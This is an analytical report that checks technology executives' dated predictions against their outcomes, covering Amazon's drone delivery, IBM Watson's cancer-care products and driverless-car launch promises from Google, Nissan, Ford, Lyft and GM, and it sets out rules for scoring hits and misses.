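# Technology Executives' AI Promises and Their Outcomes, from IBM Watson to Robotaxis

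## What counts as a kept promise

Since 2011, executives and prominent researchers at technology companies have repeatedly predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) would guide cancer treatment, drive cars with nobody watching the road, replace radiologists and write most software. Several of them now name a year when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Speakers define AGI differently, but it roughly means AI that matches people across most mental work. Many of the earlier dates have passed, so readers can check how those predictions turned out when deciding how seriously to take the AGI dates.

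People who disagree about whether a prediction came true often disagree about what the prediction was. This report therefore defines a dated claim as a public statement that a named thing will happen by a stated or clearly implied time. A claim counts as resolved once that time has passed.

### Amazon's delivery drones

On 1 December 2013, the American television programme 60 Minutes showed Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then chief executive, unveiling a drone meant to carry parcels to customers' doors. The interviewer, Charlie Rose, asked whether the "years" of work still ahead meant five or ten. Bezos answered, "could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so" (broadcast script, CBS News, *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future*, 2013).

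Bezos hedged his prediction. He had just said that he didn't want anybody to think this was around the corner, and he called himself an optimist. He also said that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, could not have the necessary rules ready before 2015, and he thought even that date a little optimistic. He was unequivocal only about the eventual result, saying "It will work, and it will happen". The deadline falls in December 2017 or December 2018, and it is fair to hold him only to the later date.

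Jeff Bezos specified the scope of his promise (what he promised, for whom and with how much human supervision) in more detail than usual. He said the drones would deliver within half an hour, carry up to five pounds (enough for 86 percent of the items Amazon delivered), cover perhaps a 10-mile radius around a warehouse and fly without a remote pilot. He did not say how many customers or cities they would serve.

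Part of Amazon's promised drone delivery service arrived early. On 7 December 2016, according to CBS News' *Amazon makes giant leap with first drone delivery*, a drone with no human pilot took a bag of popcorn and a Fire TV stick from a warehouse in Cambridge, England, to one of two customers in a private trial. The delivery took 13 minutes. Deliveries to American customers began on 22 December 2022, according to AIAA's *Amazon Starts Drone Deliveries in California and Texas Markets* (2023). The service opened in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas, which had a combined population of nearly 125,000. Only Amazon Prime members could order, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon drone delivery officially live in California, Texas*. By August 2026, Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, an article on Amazon's own news site, listed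 11 American sites and hundreds of thousands of packages delivered so far that year.

Bezos gave a hedged estimate of four or five years for the commercial service, but it took nine, four years longer than the later end of his estimate. His slip factor, which is the time something took divided by the time the speaker said it would take, was about two. Whether slip factors help with forecasting is a question for later.

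### Five kinds of claim

"Drone delivery" can mean several different events, and Amazon seems to have succeeded or failed depending on which one the reader means. The claims in later sections fall into five kinds, and each kind needs different evidence.

- A capability claim holds that a system will be able to do something. One honest test or demonstration can settle it.
- A product-launch claim holds that customers will be able to buy or use the thing. The first day of commercial service settles it, however small the service.
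- A deployment claim holds that the thing will be in real use at a stated scale. Settling it takes a count of sites, vehicles, users or deliveries.
- A claim about jobs holds that AI will remove, change or create work. This is the hardest kind to check, since employment moves for many reasons and somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the AI.
- A revenue claim holds that the thing will earn a stated amount. Company accounts usually settle it.

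The Cambridge flight meets a capability claim two years early. It does not meet a launch claim, because nobody outside the trial could place an order, and it provides very little evidence of deployment at scale. Fortune's *Flying Cars, Hyperloops and the Other 2020 Tech Predictions* (2019) still described Amazon's drones as being at the testing stage a year after the later deadline had passed. It is correct to say that Amazon delivered by drone in 2016 and also that Bezos was four years out, because these statements are about different claims.

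Most of the difficulty in the later cases comes from the gap between demonstration and deployment. A demonstration shows that something can happen once, under conditions the company picked. Deployment also needs reliability, permission, customers and a cost per use that somebody will pay. For example, FreightWaves reported in 2022 that David Carbon, who runs Amazon's drone business, expected it to deliver 500 million packages a year by 2030. His internal target for 2026 was one million, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries normal* (2026). The 2030 claim is still open, but even if Amazon hits the 2026 target, it would need to increase deliveries 500-fold in four years.

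Revenue claims are easier to score but are weaker evidence about the technology. In 2015 Urs Hölzle, a Google executive, predicted that the company's cloud business would earn more than its advertising by 2020. Fortune noted at the end of 2019 that the split that year was heading for roughly 15 percent cloud and 85 percent advertising, even though Google's cloud products had worked well throughout. A company can also sell a great deal of a product that does not do what its executives said it would.

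### The levels of driving automation

"Self-driving" has no fixed meaning in advertising or speeches, so judging claims about cars also requires the scale from 0 to 5 that engineers and regulators use. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale, and *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains it in plain words. At Level 0 the car only warns the driver or intervenes briefly. At Level 1 it continuously handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the human remains fully responsible and has to watch the road. At Level 3 the system drives, and the human must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none on any road in any conditions. The level depends on the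 role the design gives the human, so a Level 2 feature remains Level 2 even if the driver falls asleep. It applies to the feature in use, and one car can offer features at different levels. A robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, operates at Level 4 if it is limited to certain districts of certain cities. A promise that a privately owned car will drive itself anywhere is a Level 5 promise, and judging several of the deadlines that Elon Musk has set for Tesla depends on the difference between these two levels.

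### Scoring rules

A claim should be judged by the speaker's original words, because paraphrases can quickly change its meaning, as they did with Bezos's sentence. CBS News' *Amazon unveils futuristic plan*, a companion piece to the interview, had the service reaching customers "in as soon as 4-5 years". The Washington Times (2013) reported the next day that drones would be doing "much of" Amazon's deliveries within five years, a deployment claim that Bezos never made. By 2026, the paraphrases contradicted each other. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, wrote that Bezos estimated the service was "at least" four or five years away, while Digital Trends wrote that he promised it was "only" four or five. The difference affects whether he missed his estimate, because nine years is consistent with it if he said "at least".

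A promise fulfilled late still counts as a missed deadline, because the date is part of the claim. Bishop's headline and the Digital Trends article both present the 2026 expansion as Amazon finally making good on its promise, which is reasonable in ordinary speech, but anyone who planned around 2018 got nothing for it. The late arrival belongs in the record too, because delivering four years late reflects differently on the speaker's judgement than never delivering at all.

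The label "partly met" needs a stated reason, because without one it would be a way to avoid a verdict. On scope alone, ignoring the date, Amazon's drone service in 2026 partly meets what Bezos described in 2013, because it matches on weight and autonomy but falls short on typical speed and range. The five-pound limit is exactly as he described it. Greenawalt puts the fastest deliveries at 30 minutes, but most at around 60. At the site near Atlanta that opened on 15 November 2026, the drone reached the first customer 64 minutes after checkout and spent only four of those minutes in the air, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches Georgia's first Prime Air drone deliveries in metro Atlanta*. The same site serves a radius of 7.5 miles where Bezos had suggested 10, so it covers a little over half the area.

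This report labels goals and hedged estimates as such. A company that announces a target is partly trying to motivate its own staff, and a speaker who says "could it be" is giving something like a probability. If Bezos privately thought five years was about as likely as not, he should expect to miss half of all such estimates, so we can infer little about him from one miss, and less than we could from a miss after "I'm very confident." A labeled miss still counts as a miss, because speakers know that headlines drop the hedge, and some may rely on that.

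Where a claim depends on regulators, the score covers the technical part if it can be separated out. Amazon said online in 2013 that it was waiting on the FAA, and in 2016 that it would deploy "when and where we have the regulatory support needed". The Cambridge flight partly supports Amazon's account, since the drone worked there before American rules allowed it. But Amazon had to meet a safety standard to get its FAA certificate, and Bezos himself had told Rose that the hard part was building in enough redundancy and reliability to keep a drone from landing on somebody's head. That work was still incomplete in 2025, when, as Digital Trends reports, Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona and cut an internet cable in Texas, and federal investigations followed. If a regulator withholds permission because a machine is not yet safe enough, the miss is technical. Regulation is an excuse only if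 the machine was otherwise ready, and the evidence that Amazon's drones were ready is mixed.

### The missing denominator

Popular lists of failed technology predictions cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because they leave out the predictions that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a web compilation from 2026, gathers 44 statements that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. It includes only failed predictions that had a notable speaker, a checkable claim about AI or automation, a deadline that had passed by 28 August 2026, and a later published assessment.

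The failure rate can't be calculated from the list, because it includes only the 44 claims that failed. If the same sort of people also made 44 similar claims that came true, they were wrong half the time, but if they made 396, they were wrong one time in ten.

Even the numerator depends on how one counts. In a sister version, Keenable counted only one representative claim per person, and the 44 fell to 29. According to that version's headline, in the last ten years "12 of 29 named forecasters" set AI deadlines that passed unmet. All 29 missed, and the 12 are those who made their claim in 2016 or later, so the headline should not be read as a failure rate of 41 percent. Both versions also report that deadlines have been getting shorter, but the cutoff produces some of that trend, because a claim from 2025 could qualify only if its deadline fell within about 20 months. Longer-dated claims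 from the same year, which may have been more careful, are still unresolved.

The compilers flag the weak entries, including corporate goals, forecasts given as probabilities and terms with no agreed measure. Other lists are looser. Fortune published its list of ten failed predictions for 2020 on 27 December 2019, before the year had begun. One entry is a Huawei "superphone" so vaguely described that Fortune could conclude only that it "probably hasn't happened yet". Another is headed with a prediction that Toyota would make fully self-driving cars, but according to the text, Toyota had bet on autonomous highway driving by 2020, and its Lexus brand was about to introduce a car capable of it.

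People rarely record kept promises. In August 2026 Amazon said it would soon start drone deliveries around Atlanta, and it did so in November, but compilations are unlikely to include it. To calculate a usable base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that have come true, somebody would have to record every dated claim when the speaker makes it and then follow all of them, including the dull ones.

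### The choice of cases

The cases in the following sections are also a selection rather than a complete register of that sort. Each had to be famous, have a deadline that has already passed, and have an outcome that an outsider could check. Fame biases the selection most. Bold claims attract attention when executives make them, and failed ones attract it again when the deadline passes, so a famous claim is probably more likely to have failed than an ordinary one. Requiring a checkable outcome favours cars and products over slower changes in how people work. Among recent claims, requiring a deadline that has passed favours the most aggressive over those that allowed more time.

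All of these factors, except perhaps the second, bias the sample towards failure by an unknown amount. Counting hits and misses here would therefore overstate how often technology executives are wrong. The cases are better evidence of how claims fail, whether because the machine never worked, because it worked in a demonstration but then took years to reach customers, or because it reached them with a human still supervising it.

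## IBM Watson and cancer care, 2011 to 2022

On 16 February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer system, Watson, completed its win on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* over the show's two strongest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson took a clue in ordinary English, searched some 200 million pages of text and answered only if its confidence score was high enough. About 15 million people watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*.

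The next day IBM (2011) announced that it would take the technology into health care with Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company. The two companies expected their first commercial products in 18 to 24 months, or by February 2013 at the latest, according to Speech Technology's *IBM to Work with Nuance to Apply IBM's 'Watson' Analytics Technology*. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* gave only the earlier end of that range, saying the result could be ready "in as soon as 18 months".

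### The promises

IBM worked with two cancer hospitals on separate products, which later accounts often confuse. In March 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, in New York, announced an adviser for cancer doctors, which became Watson for Oncology. They planned to start with lung, breast and prostate cancers, begin pilots with a select group of oncologists in late 2012, and distribute the product more widely in late 2013. Mark Kris, the hospital's chief of thoracic oncology, said that 85 percent of cancer patients are treated outside specialised centres, where new developments can take years to arrive. A tool that gave ordinary hospitals access to a top hospital's judgement could help reduce that delay even if it never discovered anything.

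The other hospital was MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which began building its Oncology Expert Advisor with IBM in 2012. Their joint release used grander language, announcing that MD Anderson was using Watson for its "mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). The adviser would start with leukaemia, help doctors fine-tune treatment plans, flag adverse events, match patients to clinical trials and help researchers make discoveries. Most of these promises were worded as things the adviser "is expected to" do, and none had a date.

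Ginni Rometty, who became IBM's chief executive in 2012, made stronger claims in her own appearances. In 2013 she said that Watson in medicine was "so unbiased and unfiltered in how it looks at information" that it proposed ideas people would not otherwise have thought of (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Conversation with Ginni Rometty*, 2013). In December 2014 she said of the health work, "This is going to transform health care as you and I know it" (Rometty, *CEO Ginni Rometty Envisions a Bright Future for IBM*, 2014). She described a machine that learns and "operates like our brain does", and said that a hospital in Southeast Asia had just adopted it and would treat a million patients along Sloan Kettering's lines. The host introduced her as a member of Sloan Kettering's board.

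In April 2015, IBM launched a business unit called Watson Health, and Rometty told the interviewer Charlie Rose that "our moonshot will be the impact we will have on health care", adding that she was "absolutely positive about it". Business Insider's *This is CEO Ginni Rometty's biggest hope for IBM* quotes these remarks, as does Center for Genetics and Society's *IBM CEO* (2015), which also gives the date. In Healthcare IT News' later *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty on inspiration, AI, Watson, advice to young women*, the moonshot was "to have Watson help beat cancer". Rometty had also said at the 2013 and 2014 events that Watson would advise people and not replace them, and in 2014 that the whole shift would take decades.

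The Wall Street Journal obtained the transcript of an October 2013 call on which Rometty told IBM executives that Watson should reach $10 billion in annual revenue in ten years, according to IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?*. At the time of the call, Watson's total revenue to date was under $100 million. The executive in charge of the Watson division had given a nearer target of $1 billion a year by 2018, according to ITPro's *IBM creates $1bn Watson business group*. ITPro gives Rometty's target as $10 billion "over the next decade", which could mean ten years' combined sales and would be far easier to reach. If the target was annual, sales had to grow at least 100-fold in ten years, or about 58 percent a year.

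### Inside Watson for Oncology

The fullest public account of how the product worked is a September 2017 investigation by the health-news site STAT, which also appeared as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A consultation went like this:

1. Hospital staff entered the patient's details. If the hospital had linked Watson to its electronic records, the software could extract some of them, and a clinician then had to verify the result. Otherwise somebody typed. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week on this.

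2. The nurse clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson".

3. The software returned a list of treatments in three colours: green for recommended, orange for alternatives and red for not recommended.

4. It also searched the medical literature, some of which Sloan Kettering had selected, and attached studies and background information that supported its recommendation. The doctor then decided what to do.

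The colours came from a couple of dozen doctors at Sloan Kettering, who decided what information Watson needed about a patient and what it should then recommend. The literature search supplied only reading material, not the colours.

STAT's reporters watched one of the training sessions, for bladder cancer, in which three oncologists (a surgeon, a radiation specialist and a chemotherapy specialist) worked through clinical scenarios with five IBM engineers. In one scenario, a patient's cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The radiation specialist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that not every decision had a randomised trial behind it, and that it was hard to know whether something belonged in green without evidence, but they still had to pick colours. In later sessions the team would feed in real Sloan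 Kettering cases to reinforce the training by repetition.

Watson learned which treatments Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, but its training did not include data on which patients had lived longer. Rometty's claim that Watson learns was therefore true in a narrow sense. The software adjusted itself to match its examples, but it could not discover that a treatment worked better than its trainers believed.

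This design was partly a response to gaps in the medical literature. IEEE Spectrum explained in 2015 that top lung-cancer specialists make some decisions for which no journal article or guideline has the right answer, and that the only way to capture those decisions is to watch the specialists at work. Kris later said that the information doctors take from an article to change their care "may not be the major point of the study" (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2021), so software that picks up statistical patterns in text can miss what a doctor would use.

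Hand-training was also slow, taking nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer, and keeping the training current was a struggle. Kris told STAT that the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference presentation, and that the system "doesn't turn around on a dime like that".

Watson also could not explain its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, said it sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there, and the study Watson cited covered only patients in that group. He could not tell whether the suggestion was a mistake or a judgement by somebody in New York.

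### What IBM's staff told customers

An IBM sales representative claimed that Watson could sift data to generate new insights and identify "new approaches" to cancer care. That was false of this product, given how the colours were set. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, denied to STAT that relying on one hospital introduced any bias, because "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers at Sloan Kettering, called the reliance on his hospital "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the next best thing to trial evidence. His defence is reasonable, but a buyer who had heard Rometty call Watson unbiased would not have known about the bias.

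Some buyers evidently did not understand Sloan Kettering's role. A thoracic specialist at Jupiter told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that the database held the most effective treatments from clinicians around the world. STAT doesn't establish that IBM explicitly told either of them this, though it blames IBM for being unclear about Sloan Kettering's role.

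Watson's sales staff may have been offering more than its engineers could deliver outside cancer care too. *Ouch* (2019), a linguist's post on Language Log, describes a Watson representative specialising in autism who wanted to sell him software for analysing diagnostic interviews. He had already tested IBM's speech technology on such recordings and knew that it could not separate the speakers. He concluded that most IBM researchers understood the limits and that management was in a hurry to make money from the Jeopardy! win. This is one man's inference from a handful of contacts, but it fits what IBM's own staff told STAT. Andrew Norden, a deputy health chief at IBM until August 2017, said that getting Watson to suggest promising treatments in a more automated way was "really hard and nuanced".

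### MD Anderson's adviser

MD Anderson, in Houston, spent about $62 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, much of it on outside consultants. The hospital never used the system to treat patients, and the system never had customers. IBM ended its support in September 2016, and the failure became public in February 2017.

The figure comes from an audit by the University of Texas System, which owns the hospital. The auditors examined how MD Anderson had bought goods and services and found violations of procurement rules. They expressly gave no opinion on the AI system's scientific basis or capabilities. The audit is good evidence that the project was badly run. People often cite it as proof that Watson didn't work, but it provides only indirect evidence about the technology.

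Lynda Chin, who led the project and left before it collapsed, is a better source on the technology. She has a stake in how the story is told because the violations happened under her leadership, but her account to STAT is specific. The first obstacle was reading medical records, which are full of abbreviations, errors and private shorthand. She said getting a machine to understand them was "a lot harder than anyone thought". The problem was not unique to Houston. A Cleveland Clinic doctor who was working on it with IBM told IEEE Spectrum in 2015, "We are not there yet."

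Her team also had to work out how to test the safety of a machine that helps choose treatments, and how to fit it into doctors' and nurses' routines. She called data the showstopper. To find new patterns, such as a subgroup of patients who respond unusually well to a drug, the system needed records from far more patients than any one hospital treats. Even 10,000 lung-cancer patients, she said, "is still not a very big number". No network of hospitals existed to pool the records.

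Pooling data might not have been enough either, because much of the needed information was never collected. MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* opens with Paul Tang, a physician and IBM Watson Health executive, asking a surgeon when his wife would be back to her normal routines after her knee replacement. The surgeon gave vague answers, and Tang realised that the surgeon didn't know. Most doctors don't find out how their patients get on at home. This lack of records helps to explain why the product IBM did sell copied doctors' preferences instead of learning from patients' outcomes.

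IBM told STAT, correctly, that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology. The $62 million is therefore not direct evidence about the Sloan Kettering product, but it does count against the broader promise, because the MD Anderson project was the one meant to go beyond established care.

### The 2017 and 2018 investigations

STAT reported in 2017 that more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, only two of them in the United States. No independent study had examined whether it helped patients, and IBM had run no clinical trial. When asked about this, Norden replied that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either.

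The comparison is weak because a parachute's effect is enormous and visible in every case. On the morning STAT visited Jupiter, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old lung cancer patient that the oncologists had already chosen. One oncologist found the attached articles reassuring but learned nothing new from the system. If a product changes few decisions, its benefit is small or rare, and a trial is needed to detect it.

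In July 2018 STAT published a second investigation, based on internal IBM documents from the summer of 2017. According to the documents, IBM's engineers and Sloan Kettering's doctors had trained the software on a small number of hypothetical patients rather than real ones, and it had produced several examples of "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice. IBM replied that this account was out of date, that it had since improved the software, and that 230 hospitals had used its products in the care of 84,000 patients.

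IBM's reply deserves some weight, since companies also list faults internally in order to fix them, and the advice went to doctors rather than directly to patients. But the number of hospitals using a product is evidence of sales, not of whether the advice was right. It may also not be comparable with STAT's earlier figure of 50, because IBM also sold products for analysing tumour genes and for matching patients to trials. Rometty disputed the critical coverage too, in an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson. By then, if Fudzilla's *IBM touts its cancer success* paraphrases her correctly, she was saying that IBM could advance the fight against cancer even if it did not solve it.

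Watson also had defenders with no stake in IBM. In *The Shaming of Watson*, the blogger Selanikio called some of STAT's criticisms "frankly silly" and described the results, which were almost all of one kind, as "undeniably promising".

### Agreement with doctors

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which the system's advice matched that of a panel of doctors. This panel, known as a tumour board or multidisciplinary team, usually includes surgeons, oncologists and radiologists. For each patient, researchers looked up the treatment the panel had chosen and checked where it appeared on Watson's list.

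*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients in all. Its headline match rate is 81.52 percent, for the 1,807 patients in the eight studies with enough detail. This seems to contain an arithmetic slip. The paper counts 1,473 matches, but its figures for early-stage and late-stage patients add up to 1,522, or 84 percent. The difference is too small to affect anything else here.

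The definition of a match matters more, because a case counted if the panel chose any treatment Watson had marked green or orange. The more options Watson marked in those colors, the easier it was to agree with. If only green counts, the rate across all 2,463 patients falls to 52.74 percent. In the seven studies with a full breakdown, for nearly 10 percent of patients the doctors chose a treatment that Watson had marked red, and for another 6 percent they chose one it hadn't listed.

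More than half of the pooled patients, 1,000 of 1,807, come from two studies led by S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals, an Indian hospital group that used Watson and had an unusually good experience with it. Almost all of the early studies came from paying customers or had IBM staff among their authors, according to Scientific American. An unpublished study at a Danish hospital found about 33 percent agreement between Watson and doctors, and the hospital decided not to buy Watson.

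Watson's agreement with doctors varied widely by type of cancer, which a single average hides. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies of Watson and reports agreement ranging from 23.2 to 95.83 percent. The highest figure comes from just 24 ovarian cancer patients in one Chinese study. The lowest figure should be 11.9 percent, which the review's own table lists for 42 stomach cancer patients in the same Chinese study.

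Much of this variation came from differences in insurance coverage and drug approval, not medical skill. In a South Korean study of 656 patients with colorectal cancer, agreement on metastatic cases was 64.2 percent until the national insurer began to pay for a newer class of drugs called biologics. Doctors started prescribing them while Watson kept recommending the older regimens, and agreement fell to 20.3 percent. In China, agreement on metastatic breast cancer was low partly because Watson recommended drugs that Chinese regulators had not yet approved.

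Even perfect agreement could not have shown that Watson helped patients. If Watson's recommendation matches the panel's for 84 patients out of 100, those 84 get the same treatment they would have had without it, so their chances of survival are the same. Any medical benefit has to come from the other 16, and only if the doctors change their minds and the new treatment turns out better. Concordance studies don't show who was right about those 16. They count every one as a failure by Watson, including any for whom its recommendation was better. Because the colours came from Sloan Kettering, the studies mostly measured how closely medical practice in Bangalore or Seoul matched practice in Manhattan.

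Some studies measured survival. In one on stomach cancer, patients whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the rest. This difference could have arisen even if Watson's advice had no effect, because patients who are old, frail or at an advanced stage are more likely to need something outside the standard options and also die sooner. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for a similar study of colorectal cancer, where late-stage patients had both lower agreement and worse survival. Researchers could have tested whether Watson improved survival by randomly assigning patients or hospitals to care with or without it.

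Agreement with specialists is the right measure for the use Kris described in 2012. A hospital with no cancer specialist would benefit from software that reliably matches a specialist's recommendations. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia employed no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. In an American study of 88 breast-cancer patients that Wu and colleagues include, breast specialists agreed with Watson 80.8 percent of the time whether or not they saw its advice. Among doctors new to breast cancer, seeing the advice raised agreement from 62.5 to 87.9 percent, so Watson did change the decisions of less experienced doctors. Whether the changes helped depends on how well the New York doctors' preferences suit the patient, and nobody seems to have published whether Watson's advice helped patients in Mongolia. Somashekhar also valued Watson's speed,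 because for every case his tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for.

### The sale and the scores

In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, a private-equity firm, which turned it into a company called Merative. IBM kept the Watson name for other products.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial health products from IBM and Nuance | February 2013 | A Watson cancer product went to two test sites that month, through other partners | Partly met |
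| Sloan Kettering pilots (a goal) | Late 2012 | Testing began in early 2013 | Missed by a few months at most |
| Wider distribution of the Sloan Kettering product (a goal) | Late 2013 | Reached an Asian hospital around December 2014 | Missed by about a year |
| Guidance on 12 cancers | End of 2017 | Researchers eventually tested it on about 12 | Scope met, date unclear |
| $1 billion a year from Watson | 2018 | No separate figure from IBM | Probably missed |
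| $10 billion a year from Watson | October 2023 | No separate figure from IBM; health business sold | Almost certainly missed |
| MD Anderson adviser in clinical use | None given | Never happened | Not delivered |

The 2011 claim is rated "partly met" because a product did launch on time, but the launch was limited and the product was not what IBM and Nuance had described. Memorial Sloan Kettering's February 2013 release, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, named a cancer centre in Maine and a medical group called WESTMED as the first two adopters. They were to test the product and send feedback to IBM, Memorial Sloan Kettering and the insurer WellPoint.

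Wider distribution took about 33 months from the announcement instead of 21, a slip factor of about 1.6. Zhou and colleagues date commercial use from 2015, which would make the delay slightly longer. This is a modest delay for a new kind of medical software. IBM was fairly good at predicting when it could get a product to doctors, but much worse at predicting what the product would do.

The revenue targets are hard to check because IBM reported Watson's sales inside larger divisions. In June 2017, *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017) described Watson's profit and new business as unclear. Revenue from cancer care can be roughly estimated. DiSanzo put the fee at $200 to $1,000 per patient, so 84,000 patients would have brought in between $17 million and $84 million over several years, excluding consulting fees. IBM considered health care its second-largest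 market for Watson, after financial services, so other industries would have had to supply nearly all of the first $1 billion. IBM might still have reached that target by counting revenue generously, but it would presumably have announced the result.

Rometty's claim about a million patients in Asia had no deadline. The figure was probably the hospital's total number of patients, most of whom would never need a cancer adviser. Three and a half years later, by IBM's own count, its products had reached 84,000 patients worldwide. She also said that Watson would "touch a billion people" across all industries by the end of the year, which can't be scored without a definition of "touch". Her most confident statements, that Watson would transform health care and that the moonshot had already started, had no date. Under the scoring rules they can't count as missed deadlines, although by 2022 IBM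 had sold most of the business that was supposed to fulfil them.

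## Driverless car deadlines at Google, Uber, GM and other companies, 2012 to 2026

IBM came close to its launch dates for Watson but oversold what the product would do. Companies that promised driverless cars mostly described the product fairly well, but the executives who gave a launch date were usually years too early. Most of their companies had sold or shut the business before robotaxis spread. By September 2026, people in 13 American metropolitan areas could pay for a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

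### The promises

On 25 September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, went to Google's headquarters to sign a law allowing tests of driverless cars on public roads. At the signing, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would experience such a car (Mountain View Voice, *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars*, 2012).

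On the same day, Brin gave a longer timetable than this remark, which out of context sounds like a promise of cars for everybody by 2017. He said Google employees would test the cars within a year, the public would get the technology "several years after that", and autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. The timetable proved fairly accurate. Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, said in his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road* that 100 employees from outside the project had used the cars in 2013. In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car. In October 2020 the project, by then a separate Alphabet company called Waymo, opened a paid driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. If a taxi service in one area counts as commercial availability, Brin's ten-year prediction came true almost two years early.

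Carlos Ghosn, then chief executive of Nissan, made a firmer commitment in August 2013. Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready with several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020". Ghosn pointed out that in 2007 he had pledged a mass-market electric car by 2010, and that Nissan had delivered the Leaf on time. IEEE Spectrum's *Nissan Says* called the new commitment a "big, fat promise" and compared Ghosn to Babe Ruth, the baseball player who pointed to where he would hit the ball.

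Nissan never said how much of the driving the human would have to do. It demonstrated a car that kept its lane, changed lanes and avoided collisions on a highway, but it also offered disabled people "true independence and mobility", which requires a car that needs no driver. In 2019 Nissan began selling a Level 2 system in Japan that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways while they watched the road. The system roughly matches the demonstration but is no use to somebody who cannot drive. Ghosn's success with the Leaf was weak evidence that Nissan could keep the new promise, because nobody yet knew how to build a driverless car, whereas the technology for electric cars already existed.

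Urmson was more careful, saying in his talk that it was "hard to say" when the technology would arrive. He then showed a picture of his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and said that he and his team were "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated the line that July. The remark was a goal and partly a joke, but it implied a date of about the end of 2019. At that point Waymo was giving driverless rides only to a small group of testers near Phoenix.

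In August 2016 Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing in 2021. Ford's announcement, reproduced in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), said the car would be "available in high volumes" but gave no number. Ford was then expanding its test fleet to about 30 cars. Ford had specified Level 4 automation, although some headlines implied that the car could go anywhere. The cars would run only in areas that Ford had mapped and approved, according to The Drive's *Ford Says It Will Have Fully Self-Driving Cars by 2021*. Fields repeated the limit in January 2017, saying that passengers would not have to control the car "in a predefined area" (Lui, *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021*, 2017).

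A month after Ford's announcement, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went much further, writing that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides across the country within five years (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*). He expected the cars to start on fixed routes in 2017, run at under 25 miles an hour in 2018 and provide every Lyft ride within ten years, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* (2016) reported that he also predicted private car ownership would "all but end" in big American cities by 2025. Slides that Castor later presented for Lyft repeated the five-year figure while introducing Level 5, the company's driverless research unit.

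General Motors (GM) bought control of Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. In November 2017 GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors that the company would be ready for large-scale deployment in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. AP's *GM to launch self-driving vehicles in big US cities in 2019* reported that the cars would have no backup driver, but that GM did not name the cities or give the size of the fleet. Ammann said one car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its lifetime, compared with an average of about $30,000 for the vehicles GM was selling, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017).

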